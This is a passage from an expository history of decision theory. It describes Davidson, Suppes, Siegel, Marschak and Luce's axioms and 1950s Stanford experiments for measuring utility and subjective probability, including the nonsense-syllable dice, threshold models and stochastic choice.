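She gains two steps of utility by taking option 1 if it rains and loses one if it stays dry. She must then be indifferent between any two options when one is better by two steps if it rains and worse by one step if it stays dry. For example, $64 for rain and $40 for a dry day must be as good as $16 for rain and $64 for a dry day. If she preferred one of these, no single probability of rain could explain both answers.

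Axiom 11 applies when one event contains another. For example, heavy rain is also rain, so she must be willing to stake at least as much on rain as on heavy rain. This assumes she knows how the events are related, and Davidson and Suppes offer a weaker version for cases where she may not. Axiom 12 requires that, for every event in the family, she is indifferent between some two gambles on it that differ in at least one outcome. Without such an indifference, the experimenter could not calculate the event's probability.

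If the cautious chooser's indifferences are not transitive, she is not maximising expected utility, whereas if her outcomes are not equally spaced, the experimenter has picked the wrong sums of money. Suppes (1960), in *Some Open Problems in the Foundations of Subjective Probability*, distinguishes "pure" axioms of rationality from "structural" ones by asking whether an axiom still holds after some of the objects are removed. A transitive ranking remains transitive, but without $16 the cautious chooser's other four sums are no longer equally spaced, even though she is just as rational as before.

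### Why five outcomes are needed

Davidson and Suppes prove that if the twelve axioms hold, there are utilities and subjective probabilities for which the chooser is indifferent between two gambles on an event exactly when their expected utilities are equal. They construct the utilities by giving the best outcome any whole number and each lower outcome one less than the outcome just above it. They also prove that, with at least five outcomes, the probabilities are unique and the utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so utility forms an interval scale.

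Five sums are needed because sure options are banned. The simplest way to compare the step from $0 to $16 with the step from $16 to $40 would be to offer a choice between $16 for sure and an even-chance gamble between $0 and $40. Without that question, two neighbouring steps cannot be compared directly. The four sums from $0 to $64 therefore allow only one comparison, between the lowest step and the highest. If those two steps are equal, the utilities could be 0, 1, 2 and 3, but they could also be 0, 1, 4 and 5. Adding $100 makes three comparisons possible.

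| Equally good even-chance gambles | Steps that must be equal |
|---|---|
| $64 or $0; $40 or $16 | $0 to $16 and $40 to $64 |
| $100 or $16; $64 or $40 | $16 to $40 and $64 to $100 |
| $100 or $0; $64 or $16 | $0 to $16 and $64 to $100 |

Together these make all four steps equal.

Five outcomes fix the scale, but they hardly test whether the chooser maximises expected utility. Bob values every cent equally but gives the better outcome of an even-chance gamble a weight of only 0.1, and for him the sums 0, 1, 2, 11 and 20 cents still pass all three comparisons. For example, he values an even-chance gamble between 11 cents and nothing at 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 cents, the same as one between 2 cents and 1 cent. The experimenter would conclude that the step from 2 to 11 cents is worth as much to Bob as the step from nothing to 1 cent, when it is worth nine times as much.

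A sixth outcome would expose the error. If it is one step above 20 cents, an even-chance gamble between it and nothing should be as good as one between 20 cents and 1 cent. Bob values that gamble at 2.9 cents, so the sixth outcome would have to be 29 cents. But a gamble between the sixth outcome and 2 cents should also be as good as one between 20 and 11 cents. He values that one at 11.9 cents, so the sixth outcome would have to be $1.01, and no sum meets both conditions. Davidson and colleagues used six outcomes in their experiment, so it could detect a chooser like Bob.

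### Probabilities that need not add up

The cautious chooser's indifference about the weather now gives her probability of rain. Option 1 gains her two steps if it rains and loses her one if it stays dry, so

s(rain) = 1 / (1 + 2) = 1/3.

Ramsey's formula gave the same answer earlier, but it relied on her choices between gambles and sure sums.

With equally spaced outcomes, every gain and loss is a whole number of steps. Every probability therefore has the form m / (m + n), where m and n are whole numbers smaller than the number of outcomes. Five outcomes allow only thirteen values:

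0, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 2/5, 3/7, 1/2, 4/7, 3/5, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 1.

An event she gave a probability of 0.37 would violate Axiom 12, even if her beliefs about it were sensible. With more outcomes, the allowed probabilities are closer together. Given enough events, N outcomes allow a probability within 1/(N + 1) of any number between 0 and 1, so with 19 outcomes the error is at most 0.05.

This restriction conflicts with the addition rule of probability. Suppose that tomorrow may bring rain or snow but not both, and that her probability is 1/3 for rain and 1/4 for snow. By the addition rule, the probability of rain or snow is 7/12, which is not a possible value with five outcomes. Either the experimenter leaves "rain or snow" out of the family of events, or she has some other probability for it, such as 4/7. With any finite number of outcomes, some sums of probabilities will be missing. The theory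 guarantees only that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one, and that an event is never more probable than another that contains it.

Davidson and Suppes accepted this partly because a finite theory required it. Davidson and colleagues also cited some experimental evidence that people's behaviour is less likely to respect the addition rule than the other properties. If a theory does not assume the rule, an experimenter can measure someone's probabilities first and then test whether they add up.

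The theory therefore cannot handle gambles with three outcomes. If the cautious chooser gives "rain or snow" a probability of 4/7, she gives dry weather 3/7. Her weights for rain, snow and dry weather add up to 85/84. Adding a constant to all utilities would raise the value of a three-way gamble by slightly more than that of a two-way one, so the choice between them could depend on the arbitrary zero of the utility scale.

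### Suppes's alternative to Savage

In *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, also published in 1956, Suppes gives a theory in which probabilities are additive. It keeps Savage's acts and states but adds an even-chance event that is independent of the state, so the chooser can toss a fair coin to decide between two acts. Fishburn, in *Subjective Expected Utility*, describes the result as a merger of Ramsey and Savage. The theory allows any number of states, even two, whereas Savage's axioms require infinitely many.

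However, the theory requires infinitely many acts. For any two acts there must be a third whose outcome in every state is exactly halfway between theirs. Suppes illustrates this with a bread distributor who has to order 700, 800 or 900 loaves before he knows the weather. An order of 700 earns him $21 whatever the weather, and 900 earns $17 in the rain and $26.50 otherwise. If every dollar is worth the same to him, the theory requires an order that earns $19 in the rain and $23.75 otherwise. The order for 800 loaves comes close, with $19 and $24, but even if it matched exactly, the theory would then require another order with earnings halfway between those for 700 and 800 loaves. Suppes is reluctant to call the man irrational just for having too few options, and concludes that the theory does not apply to him.

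Suppes's theory also shares a weakness with Savage's, since both need acts that guarantee a given outcome in every state. For example, a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl must have a preference about an act that yields a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. Suppes could not imagine any behaviour that would convince him someone had chosen this act. The finite theory measures utility without choices that have guaranteed outcomes, but Suppes conceded that its equal spacing, though manageable in some experiments, is "not realistic in general".

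### Indifference and its approximation

The relation M represents indifference, which a forced choice never shows directly. Davidson and Suppes's own experiments approximated it instead of using Mosteller and Nogee's 50 per cent convention. If someone takes option 2 when option 1 pays 5 cents but switches to option 1 when it pays 6, the point of indifference lies between 5 and 6 cents. Davidson and Suppes admitted that axioms about this procedure would have suited the aims of their paper better than axioms about indifference. But they saw formal difficulties, and thought there were good reasons to believe that no finite list of axioms could characterize the procedure.

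A theorem that Suppes proved with the logician Dana Scott two years later supports that suspicion. In an even-chance setting, each choice between two gambles shows that one difference in utility is at least as large as another. Scott and Suppes wanted axioms that would hold for exactly those finite patterns of answers that some set of utilities fits. They showed that no finite list of axioms can do this if the axioms refer only to the outcomes themselves and do not assert that others exist. Any such list constrains only a limited number of outcomes at a time, and some larger pattern of answers satisfies all its axioms even though no utilities fit the whole pattern. As Suppes recounted in 1960, the two hoped for a while that an infinite list of axioms about adding steps together, with a few others, would be enough, but Robert McNaughton then found a counterexample with 22 elements.

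Equal spacing avoids the problem because every difference in utility is then a whole number of steps. Fishburn finds throughout the field that simple axioms need strong assumptions like this one about the set of options. Axioms that assume nothing about the set tend to be too complicated to have any intuitive appeal, and he cites as an example a 1975 condition by Marcel Richter that involves abstract polynomial rings.

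An experimenter can still check a particular set of answers. Twenty choices between even-chance gambles, for example, give twenty inequalities, which can be tested to see whether any utilities satisfy them all. But the theorem implies that no short list of rules of behaviour, of the kind that transitivity seems to be, can guarantee in advance that the utilities exist.

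## The Stanford dice experiments, 1954 to 1959

In the first half of 1954, Davidson, Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried to measure utility without assuming that people accept the stated odds. Their subjects were nineteen male students who had signed up for jobs such as stapling at $1 an hour. When each student arrived, he was told he could gamble with two hours' wages instead. If he lost the $2 early, he would have to staple for the remaining time without pay. Only one declined. The risk was smaller than it seemed, because Davidson and colleagues had privately promised the employment service that nobody would average less than $2 a session. They could keep this promise by adding gambles that won on every outcome.

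The experimenter read out two gambles at a time, and the student had to take one of them. He could write the sums down and think for as long as he liked.

### Finding an even-chance event

The procedure followed the finite axioms described above, so it needed an even-chance event. In pilot studies the experimenters tried heads or tails, odd or even numbers on a die, and whether two coins matched. Each time, most subjects favoured one outcome. They then had a die made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. Earlier research had found that such syllables remind people of practically nothing, so subjects had little reason to prefer one to the other. Siegel's widow credited him with the idea, but Moscati found no evidence to confirm or refute this.

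To test the die, the experimenters used bets that differed by a cent. Suppose a subject can win 5 cents on ZOJ or 6 cents on ZEJ, and loses 5 cents if he is wrong. If he thinks the two are equally likely, he should bet on ZEJ, and if the extra cent moves to ZOJ, he should bet on ZOJ. If every cent is worth the same to him, these two choices imply that his subjective probability of ZOJ is between 10/21 and 11/21, within 2.4 percentage points of one half. All nineteen students passed this test with several pairs of sums.

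In the pilots, a run of wins or losses had also changed people's answers to the same offer. When one syllable came up three times in a row, most subjects briefly thought it less likely to come up again. The experimenters therefore rotated three dice with different syllables. Once they began to measure utility, they let the student roll only after he had made all his choices.

### Six equally spaced sums

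The experimenters gave losing 4 cents a utility of −1 and winning 6 cents a utility of +1. They then looked for four more amounts of money, c, d, f and g, with utilities of −3, 3, −5 and 5. When an even-chance event decides the outcome, a subject is indifferent between two options if the utilities of the two possible outcomes have the same sum for both options.

| Sum sought | The subject is indifferent between | Utilities |
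|---|---|---|
| c | −4¢ for sure; 6¢ or c | −1 − 1 = 1 − 3 |
| d | 6¢ or −4¢; d or c | 1 − 1 = 3 − 3 |
| f | 6¢ or c; d or f | 1 − 3 = 3 − 5 |
| g | 6¢ or −4¢; g or f | 1 − 1 = 5 − 5 |

For someone who values every cent equally, c, d, f and g would be −14, 16, −24 and 26 cents.

The axioms use no sure options, but the first question includes one because the experimenters had no way at the time to approximate indifference without it. A taste for gambling could therefore distort c and the other three sums, which all depend on c.

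### Bounds instead of indifferences

For each indifference, the experimenters looked for two sums, one cent apart, between which the student changed his answer. Subject 1 preferred losing 4 cents for sure to a gamble between winning 6 and losing 11, but he took the gamble when the possible loss was only 10. If taking an option means liking it at least as much as the other, then

u(−11¢) ≤ −3 ≤ u(−10¢),

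and c lies between −11 and −10 cents.

The question for d depends on c, so the experimenters had to ask it once with each bound on c. Subject 1 chose a gamble between 12 and −11 cents over one between 6 and −4 cents. The second gamble's utilities sum to zero, so u(12¢) is at least −u(−11¢), which is at least 3. He also chose the gamble between 6 and −4 cents over one between 11 and −10 cents, so u(11¢) is at most 3. This puts d between 11 and 12 cents.

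Davidson and colleagues illustrate the search for f with the same bounds. For the lower bound, they offered a choice between a gamble on 6 and −11 cents and a gamble on 12 and x, setting x to −16, −20, −18 and −17 in turn. The student took the second gamble at −16 and −17 and the first at −20 and −18, so the lower bound is −18. A similar search starting from 11 and −10 cents put the upper bound for Subject 1 at −15. For g, his bounds were 14 and 18 cents.

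Each search starts from the bounds of earlier ones, so the uncertainty accumulates, as it does in any method that builds new questions from earlier answers. For the fifteen students whose utilities the experimenters managed to measure, the interval for c was always 1 cent wide. It averaged 3 cents for d and about 6 for both f and g. Subject 7's value for g could be anywhere from 10 to 23 cents.

### Nesting checks

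Up to this point, almost any set of answers would have produced bounds. To test whether the bounds belonged to an interval scale, the experimenters measured some of the sums again using different gambles. If the sums are equally spaced in utility, a gamble between 6 cents and f must be as good as one between −4 cents and c, because 1 − 5 = −1 − 3. They used this relation to find a second pair of bounds for c. Since the bounds on f are looser than the original bounds on c, the new interval should contain, or *nest*, the old one.

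For Subject 1, this check tested two predictions. The first was that he would choose a gamble between −4 and −10 cents over one between 6 and −18 cents, and the second was that he would choose a gamble between 6 and −15 cents over one between −4 and −11 cents. Three more checks used g to measure c, −4 cents and 6 cents again.

The last check shows how the theory differs from choosing the higher average payout. Subject 1 chose between a gamble on 6 and 11 cents and a gamble on −4 cents and a larger prize. The utility bounds predicted that he would switch to the second gamble when the prize was between 14 and 18 cents, and he did. Someone who cared only about average payout would not have switched until the prize reached 21 cents.

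However, the checks were less strict than they look. If the first one failed, the experimenters could move c by a cent and try again, reasoning that a taste for gambling might have distorted the opening question. A third of the subjects needed this correction, and one needed it twice. Wide bounds also made the checks easier to pass. For Subject 7, half of the first check required only choosing a gamble between 6 and −7 cents over one between −4 and −7, which anyone who prefers more money would do.

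### Which students passed, and what their curves looked like

Fifteen of the nineteen students passed all four checks. Two of the other four had been reluctant to gamble with their pay, and the experimenters later thought it had been a mistake to persuade them. The remaining two were very tense, asked for advice and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. A failed check shows that no set of equally spaced utilities fits the whole pattern of answers, but it does not show which answer was wrong.

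Twelve of the fifteen successful measurements gave a utility curve that was not a straight line. For Subject 1, the 10 cents between −4 and 6 cents were worth as much as the 5 or 6 cents between 6 cents and d, and as much as the 6 or 7 cents between c and −4 cents. His curve is therefore steeper on both sides than in the middle, so he would pay a little to avoid a small loss and also a little for a chance of a small win. By Moscati's count, ten curves had this general shape, two bent the other way, and three were compatible with a straight line.

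Davidson and colleagues compared the typical curve to a miniature version of one that Friedman and Savage proposed in 1948 to explain how the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They left open whether some differences between students arose because each student's earlier answers determined his later offers.

The experiment was well received. Moscati quotes Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, whose 1957 book *Games and Decisions* became a standard reference, as calling it "the most elegant in the area". But Luce and Raiffa doubted that the measurements could be applied outside the laboratory, and other reviewers doubted that they would extend to larger sums.

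### The probability of a one-in-four event

With the utilities in hand, the experimenters could measure the probability of another event. They made a die with two rounded ends, so that it could land on only four sides, each engraved with its own syllable. Let E be the event that a particular syllable comes up, with an objective chance of 1/4. Suppose a student is indifferent between a gamble that gives d if E happens and −4 cents if it does not, and one that gives c if E happens and 6 cents if it does not. Using the utilities of these sums,

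3s(E) − (1 − s(E)) = −3s(E) + (1 − s(E)),

so 6s(E) = 2(1 − s(E)), and s(E) = 1/4.

If he is not indifferent, the experimenter changes the −4 cents until he is. Write v for the utility of the new sum. Then

s(E) = (1 − v) / (7 − v).

If he is indifferent when the gamble costs him only 1 cent if E fails, a straight line between the two fixed points gives that loss a utility of −0.4. His subjective probability of E is then 1.4/7.4, or 0.19.

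The experimenters measured the probability in two other ways, each comparing a sure option with a gamble. One gamble was between g and c, and the other was between f and d. If the student has a single subjective probability for E, it must lie in all three resulting intervals.

Seven students took this test, and five had three overlapping intervals.

| Student | Bounds on the subjective probability of E |
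|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 to 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.21 to 0.24 |

Four of the five therefore gave E less weight than its objective chance. The midpoints average 0.206, close to the 0.195 that Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta obtained in 1948 by assuming that utility is linear in money. But Mosteller and Nogee's data seemed to show no underweighting. Davidson and colleagues included the test mainly to illustrate the method and attached little importance to the numbers.

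A taste for gambling could explain both failures. Accepting the gamble between g and c over a sure option makes E look more likely, because that gamble gives its better outcome when E happens. Accepting the gamble between f and d makes E look less likely, because it gives its worse outcome when E happens. Subject 14's interval was 0.20 to 0.21 when both options were gambles, 0.25 to 0.30 in the first comparison with a sure option, and 0.08 to 0.22 in the second. Assigning some utility to gambling itself would reconcile these intervals and those of the other student who failed.

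### Why the answers hardly ever changed

The method relies on single answers, so one mistake could shift a bound and every later bound that depends on it. Mosteller and Nogee's subjects changed their answers too often for the method to work, but the Stanford students almost always made the same choice when offered the same two options again.

Davidson and colleagues thought the main reason was that a choice between two even-chance gambles is much simpler than a poker-dice bet. A cent was also a fairly large part of the stakes, so a one-cent change in an offer was noticeable. They also collected the answers for a utility curve within about two hours, whereas Mosteller and Nogee took weeks or months. They concluded that a single choice was enough to show that the subject liked one option at least as much as the other.

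Some of this consistency may have come from memory. To find a bound, the experimenter held three sums fixed and varied the fourth. A student could easily notice that the experimenter was looking for the point where the answer changed. The researchers had tried to disguise this in the pilots, but every effective disguise took too long. The experimenter also knew which answers would confirm the theory.

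Measurements made days or weeks apart provide better evidence. Eight students returned for a second session, giving 32 intervals to compare with the first. Fourteen were identical, another twelve overlapped and six did not. Four of those six came from a foreign student who had some difficulty with the language, and the other two missed overlapping by a cent. But overlap is weak evidence when the intervals are wide, and only three of the eight students reproduced all four of their intervals exactly.

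Davidson and colleagues did not expect the same constancy in less controlled settings. For those settings, they considered Mosteller and Nogee's statistical definition of indifference "definitely superior", although they found it hard to say exactly what would confirm an interval scale under that definition.

### A threshold for inconsistent answers

The dice method was also practical only when outcomes could change in small steps, because the experimenter had to find sums of money with the right utilities. In *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model* (1956), Davidson and Suppes instead chose the outcomes in advance and allowed for inconsistent answers. The model became a chapter of the 1957 book *Decision Making*, in which Davidson, Suppes and Siegel also reported the dice experiment.

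The subjects were seven music students, and the outcomes were long-playing records that they could win. Each student first ranked six records, then made 35 choices between even-chance gambles that the ranking alone could not settle. Some of these choices included a sure option. If the student takes a gamble between x and y over one between z and w, the utilities should satisfy u(x) + u(y) ≥ u(z) + u(w). Usually no utilities satisfied all 35 inequalities, so Davidson and Suppes added the same number θ to the side that the student had chosen:

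u(x) + u(y) + θ ≥ u(z) + u(w).

*Linear programming*, which finds the smallest or largest value of a quantity under such inequalities, then gives the smallest θ for which some set of utilities fits every answer. Since larger utilities would need a larger θ, Davidson and Suppes set the smallest difference in utility between neighbouring records to one.

For example, suppose a student chooses an even chance of her first- or fourth-ranked record over her second for sure, but chooses her second for sure over an even chance of her first or third. With θ = 0, no utilities fit both choices, because she ranks the third record above the fourth. With θ = ½, utilities of 3.5, 2, 1 and 0 for the four records fit both, because the option she rejects each time has a total only half a unit higher, counting the sure record's utility twice.

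Davidson and Suppes interpreted θ as a threshold of preference. If two gambles' totals differ by more than θ, the student should always take the better one. If they differ by less, she may take either, but her probability of taking the better one should not fall as the difference grows. For any set of answers, however erratic, there is some θ that fits, so a fit is not evidence that the student has stable utilities. Davidson and Suppes therefore used the fitted utilities to predict new choices.

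They fitted a second set of records, linked to the first by two shared records, and predicted 55 choices per student in a third session.

| Prediction method | Right | Wrong | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities with the threshold | 133 | 55 | 197 |
| Utilities, ignoring the threshold | 254 | 126 | 5 |
| Rankings alone | 90 | 46 | 249 |

Of the clear predictions made from the fitted utilities, 71 per cent were correct with the threshold and 67 per cent without it. Predictions made from rankings alone were correct 66 per cent of the time. Measuring utility therefore helped mainly by making more predictions possible, rather than by making each one much more reliable.

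Poor predictions often coincided with changes in the students' rankings. Six of the seven students gave inconsistent rankings across the three sessions. One said halfway through a session that she now preferred Bernstein to Grofé, and another ranked a record of Handel sonatas first after hearing some the night before. These look like changed preferences, but in the model they can count only as close calls, which raises θ. For the one student whose rankings stayed consistent, the utilities predicted 48 choices correctly and 6 wrongly when Davidson and Suppes ignored the threshold.

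### From differences to ratios

When the outcomes are sums of money, the threshold can also permit absurd choices, as Davidson and Suppes themselves pointed out. *A Non-Linear Model for the Experimental Measurement of Utility* (Suppes and Walsh, 1959) gives an example in which a subject's threshold is 8 and the utilities of 50, 45, −45 and −50 cents are 49, 46, −47 and −51. The utilities add up to 2 for an even-chance gamble between 50 and −45 cents, and to −5 for one between 45 and −50 cents. The difference of 7 is below the threshold, so the model allows the subject to choose the second gamble sometimes, even though it pays less whatever happens.

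To fix this, Suppes and Walsh compared ratios. Suppose one gamble gains A units of utility over the other if the event happens and loses B units if it does not. The model predicts that the subject will take the first gamble if A/B exceeds a number η, the second if B/A exceeds η, and otherwise may take either. With η = 1.4, the model predicts the first gamble when it gains 6 units against a loss of 4, but allows either when it gains only 5. In the absurd example, the second gamble gains nothing in either case, so no value of η allows the subject to choose it. Changing the unit of utility does not affect η, so it can be compared between people, and a lower value means finer discrimination.

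Eight sailors from Moffett Field made choices among seven sums between −39 and 42 cents. Suppes and Walsh estimated each sailor's utilities and η, which ranged from 1.0 to 1.9, then predicted 70 choices per sailor in two later sessions. Of the 560 predictions, 128 were right, 53 were wrong and 379 fell in the range where the model allowed either choice.

Predicting that the sailors would take the option with the higher utility gave 306 right predictions, 222 wrong ones and 32 ties. Predicting from average payouts gave 257 right, 191 wrong and 112 ties. Leaving out ties, the success rates were 58 and 57 per cent.

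Suppes and Walsh's statistical test favoured utility, but they noted that this was mainly because of Subject 1, for whom the measured utilities gave 61 correct predictions and 8 wrong ones. For the other seven sailors, 245 predictions were right and 214 wrong, or 53 per cent, which is little better than guessing. Where utilities and average payouts gave different predictions for these seven, average payouts did better in 114 cases and utilities in 97. The choices were harder to predict than an average sample, because Suppes and Walsh had left out every pair in which one gamble was at least as good under both outcomes.

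The model also failed to explain inconsistent choices. It predicts that when the ratio is below η, subjects will choose the option with the higher utility more often as the ratio approaches η. Davidson and Suppes had found that most of the frequencies for the music students rose with the difference in utility, as their threshold model required. Among the sailors, only Subject 1 came close to the expected pattern, with success rates of 70, 66 and 91 per cent across three ranges of increasing ratio.

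## Choice probabilities as a measure of utility differences, 1958 to 1960

The experimenters of the early 1950s treated changed answers as an obstacle. Mosteller and Nogee used them only to locate a point of indifference, and Davidson and Suppes added a threshold to absorb them. The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak used them to measure utility. Suppose a student picks a Bach record over a Handel record eight times in ten, but a Mozart over a Brahms only six times in ten. On their view, the difference in utility between the Bach and the Handel is larger than that between the Mozart and the Brahms, because she chooses the Bach more consistently.

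Davidson and Marschak call u a utility function if, for any options a, b, c and d,

u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) exactly when P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d).

The idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner built scales of sensation by treating two differences, such as differences in brightness, as equal if people notice them equally often. Economists still use the term "Fechner representation", which Ryan (2017) defines as a utility function for which P(a,b) never falls as u(a) − u(b) rises. Davidson and Marschak's definition is stricter because it also requires equal probabilities to mean equal utility differences.

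### An interval scale without gambles

If the student picks a over b 70 per cent of the time, and b over c 70 per cent of the time, then u(a) − u(b) = u(b) − u(c). Davidson and Marschak call b a *stochastic midpoint* between a and c. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as before, so we can set u(c) = 0 and u(a) = 1, which gives b a utility of ½. Ramsey needed an even-chance event to find such a midpoint, but these choices don't involve an event, so the researcher doesn't have to separate utilities from subjective probabilities.

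Three options rarely fix the scale. If P(a,b) is 0.8 and P(b,c) is 0.6, the definition implies only that the upper step is larger than the lower one, so u(b) could be anything between 0 and ½. More options narrow the range, provided that the answers about them are consistent. The main requirement is the *quadruple condition*:

if P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d), then P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d).

It follows from the definition by adding u(b) − u(c) to both sides of u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d), which gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). A student who picks Bach over Handel more often than Mozart over Brahms must therefore pick Bach over Mozart at least as often as Handel over Brahms. If she instead picks Bach over Mozart 55 per cent of the time and Handel over Brahms 70 per cent of the time, no utilities fit her choices.

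The quadruple condition is also sufficient if there are enough options. Davidson and Marschak proved this for sets that are *stochastically continuous*. Roughly, this means that every two options have a stochastic midpoint, a smaller difference always fits inside a larger one, and any difference can be divided into finitely many equal steps as small as one likes. They proved it by converting Suppes and Winet's axioms for utility differences into conditions on probabilities.

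The economist Gerard Debreu proved a similar theorem in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), with a simpler continuity condition. If someone picks b over a with probability at most q, and c over a with probability at least q, there must be some option d that she picks over a with probability exactly q. For example, if she takes $3 instead of a record 30 per cent of the time and $6 instead of it 70 per cent of the time, then for any percentage between 30 and 70 there must be a sum that she takes exactly that often. Together with the quadruple condition, the continuity condition guarantees that utilities exist and that only their zero and unit are arbitrary.

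Continuity requires infinite sets of options, which Davidson and Suppes had worked to avoid. For a finite set, Davidson and Marschak could either assume equal spacing again, so that every option is chosen over the next one down with the same probability, or check the inequalities directly. With ten options, the experimenter ranks the choice probabilities for the 45 pairs to get a list of inequalities between utility differences. The experimenter can then work out whether there are ten numbers that satisfy them all.

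### Strong stochastic transitivity and Luce's rule

For any option, P(a,a) is taken to be ½ and u(a) − u(a) is zero, so the definition makes P(a,b) at least ½ exactly when u(a) is at least u(b). Now suppose that P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least ½. Then u(a) ≥ u(b) ≥ u(c), and the difference between a and c is at least as large as either of the two differences that make it up. By the definition again,

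P(a,c) ≥ the larger of P(a,b) and P(b,c).

This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. If the student picks a over b 70 per cent of the time and b over c 60 per cent, she must pick a over c at least 70 per cent of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity would require only 50 per cent. With only three options, the definition requires nothing beyond strong transitivity, because some utilities will always fit choice probabilities that satisfy it.

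In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed a rule that gives exact probabilities. Each option has a positive value v, and

P(a,b) = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)).

Writing v(a) as e^u(a) turns this into the logistic form

P(a,b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b))).

A single probability now gives the size of a utility difference, since u(a) − u(b) is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing a over b. If P(a,b) = P(b,c) = 0.731, the odds are 2.72 to 1 in each case and each difference is 1. The difference between a and c is therefore 2, so the odds are 2.72 × 2.72 = 7.39 to 1 and P(a,c) = 0.881. Davidson and Marschak's definition would allow any P(a,c) above 0.731. Luce's rule also covers choices among more than two options. In that form it reappears in the multinomial logit model that Daniel McFadden devised in the 1970s. *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant, 2018) recounts how economists soon used that model for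 many kinds of consumer choice.

Luce's two formulas also show that the interval scale is partly a convention. The values v fit the choices as well as the utilities u do, but equal probabilities correspond to equal ratios of v rather than equal differences in u. For example, options with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 have values of 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, therefore call such a scale only "relatively cardinal". Once the researcher has decided to represent choices by differences, only the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. They make the same point about utilities from gambles, which are unique only given the expected utility formula.

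Savage raised a more damaging objection in a letter to Luce. A boy slightly prefers a pony to an ordinary bicycle, and a better bicycle to the pony, but he wavers over both choices. He takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If he chooses the option he slightly prefers with probability 0.55 in each of the first two choices, Luce's rule predicts that he will choose the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 60 per cent of the time.

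Baccelli and Mongin treat this as a contradiction for utility differences in general, because two very small differences cannot add up to a large one. But these three options alone don't contradict Davidson and Marschak's definition, which only ranks differences. Utilities of 2 for the better bicycle, 1 for the pony and 0 for the ordinary bicycle satisfy it. A small change to the example does contradict their definition. If the boy is exactly undecided between the pony and the ordinary bicycle, strong transitivity requires him to choose the better bicycle over the pony at least as reliably as over the ordinary bicycle. He wouldn't, because a bicycle is harder to compare with a pony than with another bicycle. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) notes that Debreu's and Luce's models ignore this kind of similarity, and proposes a model that allows for it by giving up strong transitivity.

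### Choices that never vary

Nearly everyone will take 6 cents over 5 cents every time, and $5,000 over nothing every time. Both probabilities are 1, so by the definition

u(6¢) − u(5¢) = u($5,000) − u($0),

which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd". The psychophysicists had met the same problem, and exempted differences that people notice always or never. Once a choice is certain, its probability cannot rise any further, however large the difference in utility becomes.

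Davidson and Marschak dealt with this by assuming that every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. The assumption covers every pair of options in the set, including pairs the experimenter never presents, so leaving out the easy questions is not enough to satisfy it. Any set containing two different sums of money violates it, because a subject would always choose the larger sum. As an alternative, Davidson and Marschak suggested restricting the definition to uncertain choices, but they did not work out what axioms this would need and thought that doing so might not be trivial.

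Ryan's looser definition helps a little, because it allows unequal utility differences to have the same probability. However, if one cent's worth of utility is enough to make a choice certain, every larger difference must make it certain too. Someone who values every cent equally would then have to choose without error between any two gambles whose average payouts differ by more than a cent. People find it easy to choose between 6 cents and 5 because one option is plainly better, as in Suppes and Walsh's example of a gamble that pays less whatever happens. The amount at stake has little to do with it. Luce's rule cannot produce certainty, since a probability of 1 would require an infinite difference in utility.

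### A second measure of the same differences

Even-chance gambles also compare differences in utility, as Ramsey had found. Write ad for a gamble that gives a or d with even chances. If the chooser maximises expected utility, apart from some random error, she picks ad over bc at least half the time exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). The same inequality governs how often she picks a over b and c over d when there is no gamble. Davidson and Marschak therefore derive that

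P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) if and only if P(ad,bc) ≥ ½.

Suppose a student picks Bach over Handel 80 per cent of the time and Mozart over Brahms 60 per cent of the time. The student should then usually prefer an even chance of Bach or Brahms to an even chance of Handel or Mozart.

This is a demanding prediction because the left side depends on how consistently she chooses between two records, and the right side on which risks she prefers. The two sides could disagree if she knows Bach and Handel well but has hardly heard Mozart or Brahms. She may then waver between Mozart and Brahms because she is unsure which she would like, even though one would please her far more. The sides would also disagree if she dislikes risk for its own sake, because she would choose gambles by their worst outcome while her choices between records stayed the same.

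If two such different methods ranked utility differences in the same way, it would also be harder to argue that each measured only something peculiar to that method. Baccelli and Mongin argue that neither method, on its own, shows how much more someone likes one thing than another. The axioms about gambles can be read as describing her attitude to risk, and the axioms about frequencies don't refer to strength of preference. Baccelli and Mongin also find it odd to credit a person with a precise ordering of strengths of preference when her choices vary because she has no settled preferences or keeps making mistakes.

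Davidson and Marschak did not test this prediction. They used money, and people always choose the larger of two sure sums, so the left side would have been uninformative. Instead, they used even-chance gambles to test each kind of comparison separately for transitivity.

### One answer per question

A pilot study showed that choice probabilities could not be estimated by repeating each question and counting the answers. The subjects almost always gave the same answer again, even though the two gambles had the same average payout, so nearly every estimated probability would have been 0 or 1. Their remarks suggested that they remembered their earlier choices. Swapping the order of the gambles and inserting other questions between repetitions did not help. In the main experiment, Davidson and Marschak therefore never offered anyone the same pair of gambles twice.

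Seventeen students from an elementary logic class at Stanford, six women and eleven men, each made 319 choices over three sessions. Each student started with $2 in chips and played 107 of the chosen gambles for money, without knowing in advance which ones. The first 15 cards were for practice and for checking the nonsense-syllable dice, which every student accepted as fair.

The other 304 cards came from 38 lists of seven sums of money, with eight cards for each list. One list was −17, −6, 5, 13, 24, 31 and 38 cents. Earlier experiments suggested that the sums in each list would be about equally spaced in utility for most people. Davidson and Marschak used no sure options, and they paired the gambles on each card so that neither paid more than the other in every outcome.

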